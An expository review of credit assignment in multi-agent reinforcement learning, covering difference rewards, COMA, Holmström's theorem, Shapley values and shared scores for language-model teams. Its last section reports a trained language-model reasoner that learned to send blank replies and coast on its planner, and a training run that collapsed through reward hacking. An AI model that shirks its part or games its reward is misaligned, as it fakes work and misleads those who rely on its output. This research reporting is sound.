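Rockefeller, Mannion and Tumer (2019), in *Curriculum Learning for Tightly Coupled Multiagent Systems*, trained 30 rovers on targets that needed six rovers each. The average score over 50 runs was 0 with either the team reward or the difference reward. They then started training with targets that needed only one rover and gradually raised the number to six. The rovers now scored 14 with the difference reward and 9 with the team reward. Starting with the targets closer together and gradually spreading them out worked about as well. The difference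 reward had an advantage only once the rovers succeeded often enough for there to be successes to compare.

Rahmattalabi, Chung and Tumer (2016), in *D++*, changed the reward instead of the task. A difference reward compares "the world with me" to "the world without me", as they put it, while D++ asks what would happen if there were several copies of the agent:

D⁺⁺ᵢ(n) = [G(z with n copies of agent i added) − G(z)] / n

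Setting n = −1 removes the agent and gives the ordinary difference reward. Otherwise, the method adds one imaginary partner at a time until the reward is no longer zero. It then uses this reward or the ordinary difference reward, whichever is higher.

Suppose lifting the table is worth 1. If one robot stands there alone, adding one copy of it isn't enough to lift the table, but adding two is, so the robot receives 1/2. When a second robot arrives, each needs only one copy and receives 1. Once three are there, extra copies add nothing, and the ordinary difference reward gives each robot 1. Because of the division by n, a robot earns more by joining a teammate at a table than by standing alone at another.

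These rewards for a task not yet done are no longer guaranteed to be aligned. A robot that could carry a box worth 0.3 by itself would receive 0.5 for standing at a table that nobody else ever comes to. D++ also doesn't help when a task has too many agents. With four robots at the table, neither removing one nor adding copies changes anything, so all four receive 0.

Rahmattalabi and colleagues found that D++ outperformed both the team reward and the difference reward for teams of 12 robots on targets that needed three or six observers, and for teams of nine on targets that needed robots of different types. In *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems*, however, Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer found that agents using standard D++ failed to coordinate in a different test with mixed types. Copies of a robot can't supply an ability that the robot itself lacks.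 The two studies used different teams and targets, so it is unclear how general either result is.

Dixit and colleagues let each agent learn which types of imaginary partner to add. The agent counts how often each type has produced a reward and chooses types at random in proportion to these estimates, so it still occasionally tries those that have rarely worked. In a team of ten rovers whose targets needed three observers, this method did more than 40 per cent better than choosing partner types completely at random, and it kept its advantage with up to 15 types.

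In Zerbel and Tumer's method, a supervisor outside the team chooses each agent's imaginary partners. In their task, a target can hide behind any side of a building, so watching a six-sided building takes six agents. If one agent finds a six-sided building and another finds a triangular one, the supervisor might suggest helpful partners only to the second. The first gets partners that do nothing, so it receives no reward for staying. This steers the team towards the job it is more likely to complete, and teams with suggestions learned the desired behaviour more reliably. But the supervisor must already prefer one job to the other. Rewards that require a minimum number of agents are still a research problem. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) approaches it by improving how agents explore.

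### The cost of a world that did not happen

To calculate a difference reward, a designer needs to know what the team's result would have been without the agent. This is easy for the rovers, because the formula for G is known and a rover needs only the distance from each point to the next closest rover. Without a formula, the designer needs a simulator that can return to an earlier moment and run again without the agent. A team of a hundred agents then needs a hundred extra runs for every result. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* notes that rerunning from an earlier moment is not possible in StarCraft or in the real world.

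The two runs must also use the same random events. In *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, Moghaddasi (2026) computed difference rewards for simulated firefighters by replaying each step without one agent's water or firebreak. The fire spreads partly at random, so the simulator saves the state of its random number generator and reuses the same events in the replay. In a test that used fresh random events in each replay, the variance of the rewards was 934 times larger. Fighting the fire could never make it worse, yet about 47 per cent of the rewards in that test were negative, compared with none when the events were shared.

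Replaying one step takes little compute, but it weakens the alignment proof. The state at the start of each step depends on what the agent did earlier, so the second term is no longer independent of the agent's actions. In principle, a crew could earn more by holding back a fire for ten steps than by putting it out in the first step, because there is no more spread to prevent once the fire is out. A crew that clears a firebreak also gets no credit for the spread it blocks later. Moghaddasi suggests replaying several steps at a time to credit firebreaks properly.

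Where a simulator isn't available, agents can learn to estimate the counterfactual result. In *Local Approximation of Difference Evaluation Functions* (Colby, Duchow-Pressley and colleagues, 2016), each agent learns to predict the team's result from its own state and action. Its reward is the actual result minus the prediction for a default state and action. The agent needs no information about its teammates except the team's result, which the system broadcasts to everyone.

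| Task | Compared with the exact difference reward | Compared with the team reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bar problem, 1,000 agents | Nearly the same, but slower to learn | Almost 10 times as good |
| Rovers, 10 agents | 88% of the performance | 23% better |
| Rovers, 100 agents | 79% of the performance | 49% better |

Colby and colleagues also put the rover policies on five real robots, with people as the points of interest. The robots observed nine of the ten people in one trial and all ten in the next.

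It is not obvious why this method works. The default state and action are fixed, so the prediction for them is the same whatever the teammates have just done. Subtracting it therefore can't remove the noise teammates add to a result, as an exact difference reward does, and removing that noise is the main advantage of such a reward. The prediction may instead help by tracking the team's general improvement during training, so that an agent doesn't credit its latest actions with progress the others made.

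The predictions were also less accurate in the larger team. Colby and colleagues generated a million random situations, moved one rover in each, and checked whether its prediction matched the direction in which the team's result changed. The prediction matched 94 per cent of the time with 10 rovers and 78 per cent with 100.

### COMA's counterfactual baseline

COMA uses a single network, called a critic, to estimate the missing results for all the agents. During training, the critic receives the full state s and everyone's actions, and estimates the team's return, Q. The credit for agent i's action aᵢ is

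Aᵢ = Q(s, a₋ᵢ, aᵢ) − Σ π(a′ | hᵢ) Q(s, a₋ᵢ, a′)

where a₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' actions, hᵢ is what agent i has observed and done so far, and the sum runs over all the actions a′ that agent i could have taken. In place of a fixed default, COMA subtracts the average over the agent's own policy. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as a difference reward that comes from a learned critic instead of a model of the environment.

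In the two-site example, suppose the first agent is at A and the second chooses each site half the time. An accurate critic estimates 10 if the second agent chooses A and 14 if it chooses B, with an average of 12. The second agent's credit is −2 for A and +2 for B, so an update makes B more likely.

The critic's design makes this computationally practical. Eight agents with 20 actions each have 25.6 billion joint actions, far too many for a network to have an output for each. COMA's critic takes the other agents' actions as inputs and has one output for each action of the agent being evaluated, so it needs only 20 outputs, which it computes all at once.

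*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* tested COMA in four StarCraft battles against the game's built-in opponent, with 35 training runs for each. The comparison method closest to COMA uses a similar critic but subtracts the same estimate of the team's average return for every agent.

| Battle | COMA | Same baseline for every agent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 87% | 83% |
| 5 marines | 81% | 71% |
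| 5 wraiths | 82% | 76% |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 47% | 39% |

COMA won more often in all four battles, but the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap in all except the one with wraiths. In the last battle, a hand-written strategy of running into range and attacking one enemy at a time won 63 per cent of games, more than either method. These results favour the counterfactual baseline, but the improvement is moderate.

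### What the default changes

The choice of default doesn't affect alignment, as long as the default doesn't depend on the agent's action, but it does affect the noise. Suppose early in training the first agent goes to each site half the time, and the second agent must learn which site is better on average. The table gives the second agent's reward when its teammate is at A and, after the comma, when its teammate is at B.

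| What the reward subtracts | Second agent goes to A | Second agent goes to B | Tries of each site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (team reward) | 10, 14 | 14, 4 | 13 |
| Result without the agent | 0, 10 | 4, 0 | 13 |
| Result if the agent went to A | 0, 0 | 4, −10 | 22 |
| Result if the agent went to B | −4, 10 | 0, 0 | 22 |
| Average of the last two | −2, 5 | 2, −5 | 11 |

In every row, A is better by 3 on average, so the choice of default doesn't change what the agent should learn. The last column gives the number of tries the agent needs to detect this difference by the two-standard-error test. A poor default makes the reward noisier than the team reward. The average needs the fewest tries, which is an argument for COMA's baseline. Removing the agent doesn't help here, because its only teammate affects how useful the agent is at each site. With 98 more agents at distant sites, all four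 difference rewards would cancel the noise from those agents, while the team reward would include it.

The default also determines what a reward of zero means. With removal, zero means the agent made no difference, while with COMA's average it means the action was no better or worse than the agent's usual behaviour. A highly useful agent that always does the same thing therefore gets zero under COMA.

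COMA's default changes with the policy. Wolpert and Tumer had studied a reward of the same form, which they called the aristocrat utility. It causes a problem for methods that learn the value of each action, because the policy and the reward depend on each other. Policy-gradient methods avoid this problem, since the term COMA subtracts doesn't change the average update.

In some tasks the choice of default action makes no difference. Moghaddasi tried three defaults in the firefighting simulator: cancelling only the agent's firefighting, making the agent move without fighting the fire, and making it stay still. All three gave the same one-step reward in each of 256 cases.

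### Learned and replayed counterfactuals compared

Moghaddasi's simulator allows a learned counterfactual to be tested against a replayed one. Eight agents (four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft) fight a fire on a 64 × 64 grid for up to 100 steps. The score is the average burning time across the map, as a percentage, and lower is better. Eight sets of policies were trained with each reward, then tested on the same 30 new fires.

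The comparison includes a local reward that counts the cells an agent treats on or next to the fire. Like proximity credit, it depends on nearness and goes to agents whose efforts overlap, but an agent has to treat cells to earn it. Moghaddasi also repeated the training with two rules changed so that ground crews had to carry their own water and firebreaks could start from burned ground.

| Reward | Burn score | Burn score with both rule changes |
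|---|---|---|
| Shared by the team | 26.6% | 21.2% |
| Local | 24.7% | 17.5% |
| Difference reward from replay | 20.9% | 11.3% |
| Learned credit, in the style of COMA | 27.0% | not tested |

The replayed difference reward beat both the shared and the local reward in all eight pairs of runs, under both sets of rules. The local reward improved on the shared reward by only about a third as much as the difference reward did. It rewards both crews when two treat the same cell, and it rewards work near the fire even when that work saves nothing. Under the difference reward, a crew that exactly duplicates a teammate's work gets 0.

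Learned credit did no better than the shared reward. Half of its policies had stopped learning because their outputs had exceeded a limit set in the software. Removing the limit fixed that, but the score was still 27.3 per cent, compared with 26.6 per cent for the shared reward.

Moghaddasi checked four critics, and by the usual test they looked accurate, each explaining more than 90 per cent of the variation in the team's returns. But replaying the agents' possible actions to the end of the episode showed that the critics' credit was 9 to 42 times too large. Credit is a difference between two predictions, and it can be much smaller than the errors in either. Suppose returns have a standard deviation of 10 and a critic's errors have a standard deviation of 3. The critic explains 91 per cent of the variation, but if an agent's choice changes the return by only 0.2, a typical error is 15 times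 as large as the effect. The credit would be accurate only if the errors were almost identical for all of the agent's actions.

The critic is also trained only on the actions that agents took. It must estimate the results of the other 19, and those estimates can be wrong even if it fits the observed returns perfectly. Moghaddasi tried adding one-step replays of untaken actions to the critic's training data, but the resulting policies still did slightly worse than those trained on the shared reward.

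Exaggerated credit may not have held the policies back, because the learning algorithm rescales credit before using it. The order in which the critics rank actions matters more, and each critic ranked the 20 actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, even though these have different equipment and were in different places. Untrained critics did the same, so training had not taught the critics to tell the agents apart. Even 256 replays of each action were too few to establish the correct order, so it is unknown how often the rankings were wrong.

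## Dividing a reward so that the shares add up

Difference rewards rarely add up to the team's result. When two robots catch the cart in the warehouse, those two, the scout and the blocker receive a total of 4 for a success worth 1. If the third helper also takes hold of the cart, the total falls to 2. A reward rule is budget-balanced if the agents' rewards always add up to the team's result, as they do under an equal split. A firm that shares out its earnings has to meet this condition, even though the condition makes good incentives harder to achieve.

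### Holmström's theorem

Bengt Holmström's 1982 theorem concerns a team whose members produce something together and divide it among themselves. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of notes that fills gaps in the original proof, starts from these premises:

- there are at least two agents, and each chooses how much effort to make;
- effort costs the agent something, and the agent maximises its payment minus that cost;
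- more effort from any agent raises the joint output;
- nobody can observe individual efforts, so payments can depend only on the joint output;
- the payments add up to the output, whatever it turns out to be;
- the best efforts, those that maximise output minus everyone's costs, require some effort from every agent.

Output and costs also have to change smoothly with effort. Under these premises, no payment rule makes the best efforts an equilibrium.

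To see why, let G be the output, eᵢ agent i's effort, Cᵢ(eᵢ) its cost and sᵢ(G) the agent's payment. At the best efforts, a little more effort from agent i adds exactly as much output as it costs:

∂G/∂eᵢ = Cᵢ′(eᵢ)

The agent itself stops adding effort when the increase in its own payment equals the increase in its cost:

sᵢ′(G) · ∂G/∂eᵢ = Cᵢ′(eᵢ)

Both equations hold only if sᵢ′(G) = 1, meaning that each agent receives all of any extra output. But the payments must add up to G, so s₁′(G) + … + sₙ′(G) = 1. Giving all n agents the right incentives would require a sum of n. An equal split is one case of this problem, because each agent gets back only 1/n of what its effort adds.

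Border calls this short argument a "fake proof" because it assumes that payments change smoothly with output, whereas a rule could include a sudden bonus or fine. In the full proof, which covers such rules, one agent cuts its effort slightly, so that output falls by a small amount ε. Near the best efforts, the agent saves about ε in costs, so its payment must fall by about ε or more to deter it. Any of the n agents could have caused the same fall in output, and output alone doesn't show which one did. All n payments must therefore fall by about ε, a total of about nε, although the team has only ε less to divide.

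The same problem arises with the four robots that can each add 8 to a success at a cost of 5. If all four work, they produce 32, and if any one stops, they produce 24. To keep every robot working, each payment must be at least 5 lower when output is 24 than when it is 32. The payments must therefore fall by at least 20 in total, but a balanced rule can cut them by only 8, the drop in output. A balanced rule could work here if effort cost each robot less than 2, well below the 8 it adds. When agents can adjust their effort in small steps, no such gap exists at the best level of effort, because the last step costs as much as it adds.

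### Leaving part of the output unpaid

The theorem no longer applies if a team gives up balance. Suppose each robot receives 7 if output reaches 32, and nothing otherwise. A robot that works keeps 7 − 5 = 2, while one that stops gets 0, so all four working is an equilibrium. Border shows that bonuses of this kind can always support the best efforts, but they can also support bad ones. If the other three robots are idle, a robot that works produces only 8, receives nothing and loses 5, so nobody working is also an equilibrium.

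In a human team, somebody has to keep the money that the rule doesn't pay out. That person keeps 4 when all four work and 24 when one stops, so they would profit by paying one worker 3 to stop. *階層組織の失敗* (鵜野, 2024), a review of a 1984 paper by Eswaran and Kotwal, discusses this second incentive problem, which arises with the person brought in to solve the first.

The theorem also depends on agents caring only about their average payment. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, examines a "massacre" contract that punishes all but one agent when output is too low. If the agents dislike risk, this contract can sometimes achieve the best efforts with a balanced budget. Suppose output falls from 32 to 24 when one of four robots doesn't work, and the contract then fines three robots at random and gives their fines and the whole output to the fourth. However large the fines are,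 a robot's average payment is 6, which is only 2 less than its equal share of 32, so a robot that saves 5 by not working still comes out ahead. Standard reinforcement learning maximises the average return, so larger fines would give ordinary learning agents no more reason to work.

### The Shapley value

If a designer does want the rewards to add up, the best-known way to divide them is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s. Imagine assembling the team one agent at a time, and credit each agent with the amount by which its arrival raises the result. An agent's credit depends on who arrived before it, so the Shapley value averages over all possible orders of arrival. If v(S) is what a group S would achieve without the others, agent i in a team N of n agents receives

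φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of agents in it. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

The Shapley value is the only rule with all four of these properties:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of the whole team.
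- Symmetry: two agents that add the same amount to every group receive the same share.
- Null player: an agent that adds nothing to any group receives nothing.
- Additivity: an agent's share of two tasks together is the sum of its shares of each.

*Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists the first three and a property it calls coherency. Under coherency, if an agent's contribution to each group stays the same or increases, the agent cannot receive less.

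In the warehouse, suppose the catch requires the scout, the blocker and any two of the three robots that took hold of the cart. The three rules then give these rewards:

| Robot | Equal split among nearby robots | Difference reward | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 0 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Blocker | 0 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Each of the three holding the cart | 0.25 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Passer-by | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
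| Total | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The last column gives the most sensible description of who contributed. The passer-by gets nothing, the two distant robots get credit, and the three holding the cart get some even though the team could have spared any one of them. The scout and the blocker get more because the team had no substitute for either.

### A fair share can be a poor incentive

In the two-site example, site A is worth 10, site B is worth 4, and each needs only one agent. If both agents are at A, whichever arrives first adds 10 and the other adds 0. Averaging over the two orders of arrival gives each agent a Shapley value of 5, the same as an equal split. An agent that moves to B adds 4 in either order, so its share falls from 5 to 4. Both agents therefore stay at A, and the team collects 10 instead of 14.

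This division is fair, since two agents that are equally responsible for a success worth 10 receive 5 each. But a fair division of credit does not necessarily give agents an aligned incentive. An agent's share measures its responsibility for the result the team got, whereas a good incentive depends on how that result would change if the agent did something else. At A, the team would lose nothing if an agent left, so that agent's difference reward is 0.

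Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman (2014) note in *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* that an equal split and the Shapley value give the same shares at a single site whenever the site's value depends only on how many agents are there. In that case, all the results on crowding under an equal split also apply to the Shapley value, including the guarantee of at least half the best possible outcome in covering games.

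Gopalakrishnan and colleagues also show that a Shapley value for one objective is equivalent to a marginal contribution, or difference reward, for another. In the two-site example, the other objective is the potential from the section on crowding, which is 15 with both agents at A and 14 with one at each site. Removing an agent from a shared site A lowers the potential by 5, from 15 to 10, and 5 is also the agent's Shapley value. Agents rewarded with their Shapley values therefore behave as if the designer preferred both of them to be at A.

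A different budget-balanced rule can't solve the problem in general. Marden and Wierman (2013), in *Overcoming the Limitations of Utility Design for Multiagent Systems*, prove that rewards that are local, scalable and budget-balanced cannot guarantee that the best arrangement is an equilibrium. The two-site example shows why. When both agents are at A, their rewards add up to 10, so at least one of them receives 5 or more. Suppose this is agent 1, and that it can reach both sites while agent 2 can reach only A. The best arrangement puts agent 1 at B, where it receives 4, but it can get at least 5 by moving to A. A rule that favoured agent 2 at A would fail in the same way if agent 2 could reach both sites and agent 1 could reach only A.

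Marden and Wierman avoid the limit by letting rewards depend on an additional state as well as on who is at each site. Dropping balance is simpler, but the designer gives up control over what the rewards add up to. With difference rewards, as Gopalakrishnan and colleagues point out, the best arrangement is always an equilibrium, and computing an agent's reward takes only two evaluations of the team's result.

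### The Groves and Clarke mechanisms

Economists made a similar trade in the early 1970s, when Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, building on work by William Vickrey, designed rules for group decisions that give up budget balance in return for honest reports. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2024), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, define the general form. Each participant i reports how much it values every option. The mechanism picks the option b* with the highest total reported value and charges participant i

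pᵢ = hᵢ − Σ vⱼ(b*), summed over the other participants j

where vⱼ is participant j's reported value and hᵢ may depend on the others' reports but not on i's own. After the charge, participant i is left with the total value of the chosen option minus hᵢ. It can't influence hᵢ, so it does best when the mechanism picks the option with the highest true total, which honest reporting achieves. Clarke's version sets hᵢ to the highest total the others could have had if i's preferences had not counted.

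Suppose three companies share a robot that can clean one of two halls tonight. Company X values the first hall at 6, while Y and Z value the second at 4 and 1. The first hall wins by 6 to 5. Without X, Y and Z would have gained 5, so X pays 5 and gains 1 overall. Y and Z pay nothing. If Y reports 7 instead of 4, the second hall wins, but Y pays 5 for a clean hall it values at 4.

The 5 that X pays has to leave the group, because simply dividing it among the three companies would let each company's report affect its own refund and could make lying profitable. Participants can also coordinate false reports, and *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018) describes such mechanisms as fragile to collusion. For example, if Y and Z both report 7, neither report changes the outcome on its own, so they get their hall and pay nothing.

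These payments resemble difference rewards because in both cases the agent receives the group's total minus a term it cannot influence. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a reference work that matches concepts from game theory with those of reinforcement learning, pairs these payments with the counterfactual baseline.

However, a difference reward subtracts what the others would earn without the agent if their actions stayed fixed, while Clarke's rule subtracts what they would earn if they could choose again. With one agent at each site, the agent at A has a difference reward of 14 − 4 = 10. If the remaining agent could choose again, it would move to A, so the payment under Clarke's rule would be 14 − 10 = 4. The incentives are the same because neither subtracted term depends on what the agent does.

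The larger difference is that Clarke's mechanism is designed to get the companies to report truthfully what the halls are worth to them, which only they know. A trained robot has no private preferences to report, since the designer wrote its reward and can calculate the team's result. Clarke's mechanism also chooses the best option once it has the reports, whereas agents trained on difference rewards have to find a good arrangement by trial and error and can get stuck. The two robots described earlier, one at A and the other at a worthless site, would stay put under difference rewards just as they did under a team reward.

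### Why training rewards need not balance

A training reward is a number in an update formula, so giving 32 to one robot doesn't leave less for the others. The designer can give each of the four working robots the whole 32, for a total of 128, which makes the effort worthwhile. Holmström's obstacle disappears because his premise that payments add up to output no longer holds.

The designer could also subtract 24 from each robot's reward. When all four work, each receives 8 and the rewards add up to 32, as under an equal split. When one stops, each receives 0, although output is still 24. In a firm, somebody would have to take the missing 24, but in training it is just a baseline.

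Holmström's premise that individual actions can't be observed also often fails, because the designer of a simulator can usually see what every agent did. Rewards can therefore depend on individual actions as well as on the joint output. In a team of fixed size, dividing the team's result by n does no harm unless effort is penalized. If the designer penalizes each agent in full for its effort, the division needlessly recreates the free-riding problem.

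Rewards that total more than the team's result can still be a sign of trouble. Giving every agent at a site full credit breaks the condition in Vetta's theorem that the total not exceed the result. But a high total doesn't itself cause crowding, since a team reward adds up to n times the result and causes none. In covering games, difference rewards meet Vetta's condition without being balanced, because their total can fall below the result but never exceed it. They therefore keep the theorem's guarantee of one half and also make the best arrangement an equilibrium, which no balanced rule can guarantee.

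### When the shares are real

The argument fails if the rewards stand for something scarce. Suppose four companies each own one of the robots and divide a fee for every cart caught. Each company will train its robot to earn it money, so the reward in the update formula is now a share of a real payment. If the companies can observe only the total number of carts caught, Holmström's theorem applies to them as it would to human workers. They could improve the incentives by logging what each robot did, or by finding an outsider to absorb any difference between the fee and the total paid to the companies.

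Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation Design*, study a related case, in which a platform has a fixed budget B for independent contributors. Each contributor i has a private cost cᵢ and decides whether to take part. The platform observes who takes part but not the costs. If the group S takes part, the platform could pay each member in proportion to its Shapley value, B·φᵢ/v(S), which always uses the whole budget. It could instead pay in proportion to marginal contributions:

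B · [v(S) − v(S without i)] / v(S)

These payments stay within the budget if each contributor adds less when more take part, as in covering games, but they may leave some of it unspent. For example, if two providers offer the same dataset, each receives 0 when both take part, although either would receive the whole budget alone.

Shapley payments, surprisingly, may have no equilibrium in which each contributor makes a definite choice, so contributors could keep joining and leaving. Marginal-contribution payments always have one if every cost is below the budget. The proof uses the quantity

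v(S) · Π (1 − cⱼ/B), with the product taken over the members of S

A contributor gains by joining or leaving exactly when doing so raises this quantity. Since every profitable change raises it and there are finitely many groups, the changes must eventually stop, but this can take an extremely long time.

Anagnostides and colleagues compare the value at equilibrium with the best the platform could have achieved within its budget if it had known all the costs. If no contributor's cost exceeds a tenth of the budget, every such equilibrium of the marginal-contribution rule reaches at least 47 per cent of that value. No deterministic rule that ignores private costs can guarantee more than half. Under the same limit on costs, if contributors use any of a broad class of learning algorithms, the long-run average is at least 40 per cent. This also holds for Shapley payments, even though contributors'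 behaviour under them may never settle.

Neither guarantee holds for tasks that require several agents at once. If two robots are both needed to lift a beam, removing either one loses the task's full value, so the marginal-contribution rule would give each robot the whole reward, for a total of twice the amount available.

Real payments of this kind already exist. Anagnostides and colleagues cite Parallel, a startup building a search engine for AI agents, whose Index programme aims to pay publishers according to an estimate of each source's Shapley value.

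A fixed compute budget is a less clear-cut case. If a designer has 100 hours of processor time to divide among a team, an hour for one agent is an hour less for another, so agents trained to maximise their own share would compete directly. Ishiguro and Yasuda (2018), in *Moral Hazard and Target Budgets*, examine the corresponding problem in firms, where an employer fixes the total wage bill before any output appears. Such budgets can arise when nobody can verify performance and the employer relies on subjective evaluations. But a designer who owns all the agents can divide the processor time by one rule and set the training rewards by another. The budget limits those rewards only if the designer uses the compute allocation as the reward.

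### Estimating Shapley values in training

Researchers have nevertheless built Shapley values into multi-agent training, even where no budget requires it. The main obstacle is the amount of computation. An exact calculation needs the value of every possible group of agents, and n agents form 2ⁿ groups. That is 1,024 values for ten agents, about a million for twenty and more than 10³⁰ for a hundred. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which covers the use of Shapley values to explain machine-learning predictions, describes exact calculation as generally infeasible beyond about twenty participants.

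The usual shortcut is to sample random orders of arrival and average each agent's contributions. The estimate is correct on average, and halving its typical error takes four times as many orders. With both agents at site A, for example, any one order credits an agent with either 10 or 0. Averaging a hundred orders estimates the agent's share of 5 with a standard error of 0.5, and averaging four hundred reduces the error to 0.25. For a team of a hundred agents, a hundred orders require about 10,000 evaluations for each result, compared with about a hundred for difference rewards.

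Most of these groups never act on their own during training, so the designer has to decide what the absent agents would have done and then either run a simulator or train a network to predict the result. A network trained on full teams must extrapolate to groups of two or three, so its errors could be worse than those of the learned critics in Moghaddasi's firefighting tests, which only had to evaluate a change in one agent's action.

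*Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2024) extends the Shapley value to Markov games with a team reward and derives two algorithms from it, SHAQ and SQDDPG. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes another method, which trains models of the environment's transitions and rewards, uses them to estimate what each group of agents would achieve, and replaces each agent's advantage in PPO with the resulting Shapley value. The same paper reports that algorithms of this family are notoriously unstable because they have to learn so many group values. It instead trains credits to satisfy Shapley's axioms directly, without calculating the formula. Some methods use Shapley's name without calculating the value. For example, *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) trains language-model agents on how much worse the result gets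 when one agent is masked out, which is in effect a difference reward.

*A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for using the Shapley value. In a convex game, where an agent adds more to larger groups, the Shapley value lies in the core, so no subgroup could get more by working alone. This matters for companies that can leave a joint project, but agents in training can't leave. The game at a crowded site isn't convex either. Each of the two agents at A could earn 10 alone, so no division of 10 between them would give both as much as they could earn alone.

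Credits that add up have a practical use in learning. Value decomposition compares the sum of the agents' terms with the team reward, and efficiency, the first of Shapley's properties, makes this comparison possible. But the designer can satisfy efficiency in the network's estimates without giving each agent its Shapley value as a separate reward.

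## Shared credit in teams of language models

Designers who train teams of language models usually give every model the whole final score rather than dividing it. In a typical team, each model has a role, such as planner, solver or checker, set out in written instructions called a system prompt. The roles may belong to separate models or to one model that works under several system prompts. The models take turns adding messages to a transcript they can all read. After the last message, software checks the team's answer and records a single score, often 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

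### One score for a whole transcript

A common training method is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It is a policy-gradient method that takes its baseline from repeated attempts instead of a second network. The team attempts the same question several times, and each attempt receives the advantage

A = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

If a team attempts a question eight times and gets it right twice, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct attempts get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.58. In the simplest version for teams, every message in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. A planner that suggested the wrong method therefore gets 1.73 if the solver ignored the suggestion and found the answer.

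Giving the score to every model that takes part in an attempt is a team reward when the same models always take part. It becomes proximity credit when a model can influence whether it takes part. Suppose a third model can either post a comment or pass, and the other two solve a question 80 per cent of the time either way. If only the models that posted receive the score, the third model receives an average reward of 0.8 for commenting and 0 for passing. It will learn to comment on everything, even if the comment is only "I agree" under a finished solution. If a model that passes also receives the score, the average reward is 0.8 for both choices, so training does not favour either.

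A designer could easily miss the difference, because the two rules give identical rewards whenever all the models post. The extra comments do harm only when they distract the solver or take time the third model could have used for a question the others can't solve.

### A reasoner that stopped reasoning

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that a model can also stop contributing when it is required to take part. The paper studied ReMA, a training method in which a planner breaks a mathematics problem into steps and a reasoner carries them out. The two alternate until the planner declares the work finished. Both roles use the same network with different system prompts, and the final result determines the update for every turn.

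In one example, the team had to count the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE. The planner overlooked the repeated E and worked out 2,520 by itself. The reasoner sent a blank message and then, when the planner ended the discussion, gave 2,520 as the answer. A team trained with the researchers' own method correctly answered 1,260 because its reasoner counted the letters.

To measure laziness, Zhang and colleagues masked one step so that the network could not use its text, then calculated how much the network's predictions for the next step changed. A small change meant that the masked step had little influence. Before training, the planner and the reasoner both had considerable influence. During training with ReMA, the reasoner's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew.

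They also tested the teams on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems:

| Team | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.0% |
| Trained with ReMA | 74.4% |
| Trained with ReMA, with prompts against trivial replies | 75.6% |
| Fourth configuration | 78.4% |

The paper does not describe the configuration that produced the last score. It is probably the full method, whose score in the main comparison, 78.6 per cent, differs by one question.

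The drop from 75.0 to 74.4 is only three questions, too few to show that training made the team worse. The influence measurements and a comparison across seven sets of problems are stronger evidence of laziness. In that comparison, the ReMA team averaged 52.0 per cent, a single model trained with GRPO averaged 55.1, and the full method averaged 58.4.

### Why the shared score is not the whole cause

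The reasoner was not free-riding in the sense used earlier, because a fuller reply would have cost it no reward, and it would have shared in any improvement. Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness to a detail of the training formula instead. To keep long conversations from dominating the update, the version of GRPO used in ReMA divides each turn's contribution by the number of turns in the attempt, T:

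update from one turn = (1/T) × advantage × direction that makes the turn's text more likely

Suppose two correct attempts both have an advantage of 1, but one takes two turns and the other takes four. Each turn counts for 1/2 in the short attempt and 1/4 in the long one, so training reinforces the choices that led to the short conversation twice as strongly. Attempts with blank or copied replies had fewer turns on average than the rest in the first 20 training steps.

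This explanation covers only successful attempts. The paper adds that when both attempts fail, training penalises the short one less, but the formula implies the opposite. With an advantage of −1, each turn counts for −1/2 in the short attempt and −1/4 in the long one. The division therefore favours short conversations among successes and long ones among failures, and the two effects would tend to cancel if short and long attempts succeeded equally often. Training still favours brevity at points where an attempt is already more likely than average to succeed, such as after the planner has worked out the answer. A blank reply also does the least damage at those points.

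The experiments suggest that the division is one of several causes. Zhang and colleagues report that removing it reduced the laziness but did not eliminate it. Their full method also rewards each step for its influence on the next one. On four sets of problems, restoring the division to that method lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 7.5 percentage points, and removing the influence reward lowered it by 1.8 to 10 points. These figures are rough because two of the sets have only 30 and 40 questions.

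To estimate a step's influence more reliably, the method groups steps that express nearly the same idea in different attempts and averages their influence. The printed formula gives a lower value to a step that made the next one more likely, presumably because of a sign error. Even with the right sign, the influence term can reward a confusing message, which may change what follows as much as a helpful one. The term therefore has a weight of only 0.1, and the final result still determines most of the reward.

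Training collapsed after about 30 steps when the researchers tried a more direct approach, adding a separate model's score for the quality of each turn. They attribute the collapse to reward hacking.

### Removing an agent

Several methods published in 2026 replace the shared score with an estimate of what each agent contributed. They differ mainly in what they compare the team's result with.

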